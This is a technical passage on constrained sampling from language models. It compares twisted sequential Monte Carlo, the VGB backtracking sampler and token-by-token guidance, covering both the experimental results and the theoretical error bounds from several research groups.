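Rohatgi and colleagues tested VGB on both tasks, but they stopped each walk at the first complete text. This saves a great deal of time but gives up the guarantee of exact proportions. In the five-bit example with masking's twist, the first complete string is 00000 with probability 5/36, or about 14%, which is much closer to the correct 5.9% than masking's 50%. With a perfect twist, stopping early would still give exact proportions in this example.

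The bracket task uses a small language model trained on balanced strings of 32 brackets, 80% of them square. The model correctly completed a prefix of 16 round brackets only 2.8% of the time. The twist, which estimates future success, came from 10,000 of the model's own completions. The table compares 3,000 completions from each method. The best-of-8 method draws eight candidates for each token and keeps the one with the highest estimate. A step is one move of the walk for VGB and one drawn token for the other methods.

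| Method | Correct | Different correct strings | Steps per string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

Best-of-8 is the most accurate but keeps returning the same few strings. VGB is nearly as accurate as Best-of-8, and its outputs are as varied as those of token-by-token guidance. Adding momentum makes VGB's walk less likely to reverse direction, which cuts the number of steps by a factor of five.

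Rohatgi and colleagues also measured the proportions more directly, using the true constraint at the end so that every output was valid. For 12 unusual prefixes, they compared where the opening brackets fell with where they fall under the target. VGB's error was lower than that of token-by-token guidance for all 12, averaging 0.25 compared with 0.39. Adding momentum removed this advantage. VGB took 416 steps per string on average, while rejection sampling, which is exact, took about 604. That reduction of less than a third is small for a method that is still approximate, but these strings are short, and the gap widens quickly as texts get longer.

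On the Python task, a 500-million-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The error in the distribution of list lengths was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-by-token guidance, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were about equal in the types of items they used and the number of different test cases they wrote.

The same model was also tested on writing 32 tokens without the letter "e", which it managed unaided in only 6 of 10,000 tries. Rohatgi and colleagues used an untrained twist, setting ψ(u) to zero if the prefix u contained an "e" and otherwise to α to the power of the number of tokens left, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. Token-by-token guidance with this twist is ordinary masking for any α. VGB deletes a token with probability α/(α + m), where m is the total probability the model gives to the tokens the mask allows. With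 α = 0.3, it deletes a token 23% of the time where the mask removes almost no probability, but 86% of the time where the mask leaves only 5%. It therefore tends to back out of prefixes that can only continue with unlikely words, such as "hamburgars" in one masked sentence. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than masked ones, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

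Lagging estimates like those in the theoretical example can also arise in training. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with blocks of four or five bits, in which the last bit of each block depends on whether the number of earlier 1s is odd or even, and must be 0. Their networks quickly learned to recognise a block that had already failed, but took longer to learn to predict the failure one bit earlier. For much of training, VGB therefore found valid strings faster than token-by-token guidance, and its lead grew as the strings got longer.

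A twist's inputs also affect whether it reveals past mistakes. On the Python task, VGB produced more correct test cases than token-by-token guidance when the network received the average of the model's internal representations of all tokens so far. VGB had no advantage when the network received only the representation of the latest token.

### How many particles keep the errors in check

Sequential Monte Carlo can't delete tokens, but it can drop a whole partial text by resampling when later estimates are low. The earlier bound by Golowich and colleagues on its total variation distance from the target, √(H² × C × (D + 1) / N), grows with the twist's error. That error is D, the largest chi-squared divergence between the ideal intermediate targets and the ones the twist produces. C is again the largest factor by which the target raises the probability of any next step.

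The factor D + 1 measures the errors in the twist. For each prefix length, it is the average of ψ/c over prefixes from the target, multiplied by the average of c/ψ over the same prefixes, where c is the true completion probability. If the twist is correct for half of the prefixes and overrates the other half by a factor of nearly six, D is 1. With H = 100, C = 2 and D = 1, the bound guarantees a distance of at most 0.1 with four million particles. A perfect twist would still require two million by the same formula, so these large errors only double the number, because they enter the bound as a constant factor and don't compound from step to step.

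Large values of C can be a more serious problem than errors in the twist. Suppose a text must contain "amazing" and only one position is left for the word. The target then gives the word probability 1. If the base model gives it a probability of one in 100,000, C is 100,000. The number of particles that the bound requires for a given distance grows in proportion to C. A proposal that follows the twist avoids this problem because it raises the word's probability.

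D can also be infinite if the twist gives a few rare prefixes far too low a value. Golowich and colleagues prove a variant of the bound that excludes those prefixes and adds their total probability under the target to the error, so rare mistakes increase the error only slightly.

Even with a perfect twist, SMC needs more particles for longer texts because its weighting is slightly biased. In the example behind this result, the base model writes fair bits and the potential doubles with each 1, so under the target each bit is 1 with probability 2/3. SMC gives particles that have just drawn a 1 twice the weight of the others, then divides by the total. When many particles draw a 1 in the same step, the total is larger, so each of them counts for less. This lowers the probability of a 1 by at least 4/(27N) at every step, where N is the number of particles. With ten particles and 400 bits, the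 output averages about six too few ones, while the standard deviation of the number of ones is about 9.4. To keep the bias small compared with this random variation, the number of particles must grow with the square root of the length.

Accepting or rejecting each particle separately removes this bias, but imperfect estimates impose another limit. Golowich and colleagues prove that if the estimates are off by a constant factor, the number of particles must grow at least as fast as log H / log log H, where H is the number of steps, unless the method looks ahead by using estimates for later steps to decide which particles to keep now. With the constants in their proof, this bound is little more than one particle even for a million steps, so it matters more for theory than for practice.

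VGB has to take its steps one after another, whereas SMC can extend all its particles at once and finish in H rounds. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the true value, SMC can also reduce its error as quickly as VGB. It does this by accepting each run with probability proportional to its estimate of Z and otherwise starting again.

None of these bounds predicts how many mathematics problems a model solves, since less accurate twists often did better on MATH500. Golowich and colleagues varied the twists' accuracy on 10 of these problems by making the verifier's probabilities more or less extreme. They suspect that extreme scores are better at rejecting wrong partial solutions but also reject some kinds of correct solution. Losing those correct solutions makes D very large but matters little when only one correct answer is needed.

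### Errors from one token to the next

Zhu and Lu measure errors locally, by comparing the estimate for a prefix with the average estimate after one more step. The Bellman error is at most ε if the two are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other. A consistent twist has a Bellman error of zero, and it is perfect if it also uses the true potential for complete texts.

With this measure, they prove that poor estimates can be almost useless. Their lower bound applies to any algorithm that learns about the model only by sampling next steps and about the future only from the estimates. In the worst case, the time needed to sample within total variation distance 1/3 of the target distribution grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2H/3). For H = 100 steps, this is about 10²⁰ if ε is 1, about 575 if ε is 0.1, and about 2 if ε is 0.01. If the only restriction is that the estimate changes by at most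 a factor L in any step, the bound becomes L^(2H/3), which is exponential in H for any L above 1.

The exponential growth disappears once ε is about 1/H, because (1 + 1/H)ᴴ never exceeds e. For this case, Zhu and Lu give upper bounds. Token-by-token guidance has a total variation distance of at most 2Hε, so a Bellman error of 0.001 over 100 steps guarantees a distance of at most 0.2. SMC with the base model as the proposal can reach any chosen distance δ with

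L⁶ × H × (1 + ε)^(6(H−1)) / (2δ)

particles. For H = 100, L = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is about 12 million. With ε = 0.1 instead, the formula gives about 10²⁹.

They also analyse a sampler that proposes whole texts by token-by-token guidance and accepts or rejects each one by the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It is much like the version of the regrowth sampler that always restarts from the beginning. High accuracy takes this sampler little extra time. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many particles under the SMC bound, but only three times as many proposals here.

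This exponential lower bound is compatible with the results for VGB, which runs in polynomial time even if every estimate is off by a factor of two, because the two papers make different assumptions. In the cases that Zhu and Lu use for their lower bound, small one-step errors can compound until an early estimate is exponentially far from the truth. The VGB theorem excludes these cases by limiting how far every estimate can be from its true value. If the Bellman error is at most 1/H and the final potential is exact, however, every estimate is within a factor of e of the truth, so VGB's condition also holds.

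| Source | Condition on the estimates | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohatgi and colleagues | Each is within a constant factor of the truth | VGB | Any accuracy, in about H³ steps per text |
| Rohatgi and colleagues | The average ratios to the truth are bounded | VGB | Most target texts are not too rare, in about H⁵ steps |
| Golowich and colleagues | The average ratios to the truth are bounded | SMC | Small total variation distance, with about H² particles |
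| Zhu and Lu | Each one-step error is at most about 1/H | SMC | Small total variation distance, with about H particles |

The three-letter example shows how much the choice of error measure matters. With ε = 0.1, no estimate is more than 10% off, but the Bellman error is 5%, far above 1/H for 400 letters. The bound of Golowich and colleagues gives about 24 million particles for a distance of 0.1, while the formula of Zhu and Lu gives more than 10⁵⁰. Their theorem doesn't strictly apply to a yes-or-no constraint like this one, because a forbidden letter takes the estimate to zero in one step, which no finite L allows.

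### Why good estimates are hard to get

These guarantees don't contradict the proofs that exact conditioning is intractable, because the guarantees show that approximate sampling is feasible wherever rough estimates are available, but not how to obtain the estimates. A twist that is within a constant factor of the true value for every prefix would also estimate Z to within that factor, which is NP-hard in general.

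Estimates can do well in training and still fail to meet these conditions. Training by regression usually controls the average error over texts from the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a low average error can be insufficient, because the estimates may be accurate on nearly everything the base model generates but wrong on the rare prefixes that make up most of the target distribution.

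A small absolute error is not enough either. Suppose the model writes 60 fair bits and only one secret string is valid. A twist that gives zero to every prefix of up to 30 bits and the correct value to every longer one is never off by more than one billionth. But a sampler gets a nonzero value only after drawing the first 31 bits correctly by chance, which takes on the order of a billion tries.

The error has to be small relative to Z. Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the error is at most a fraction ε of Z for every prefix, and Z is roughly known, adding ε × Z to every estimate meets the condition for their weaker guarantee. About one Gemma-2B text in 435 contains the word "amazing", so for that constraint an error of 10% of Z is about 0.0002. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open when ordinary training can produce twists that satisfy any of these conditions.
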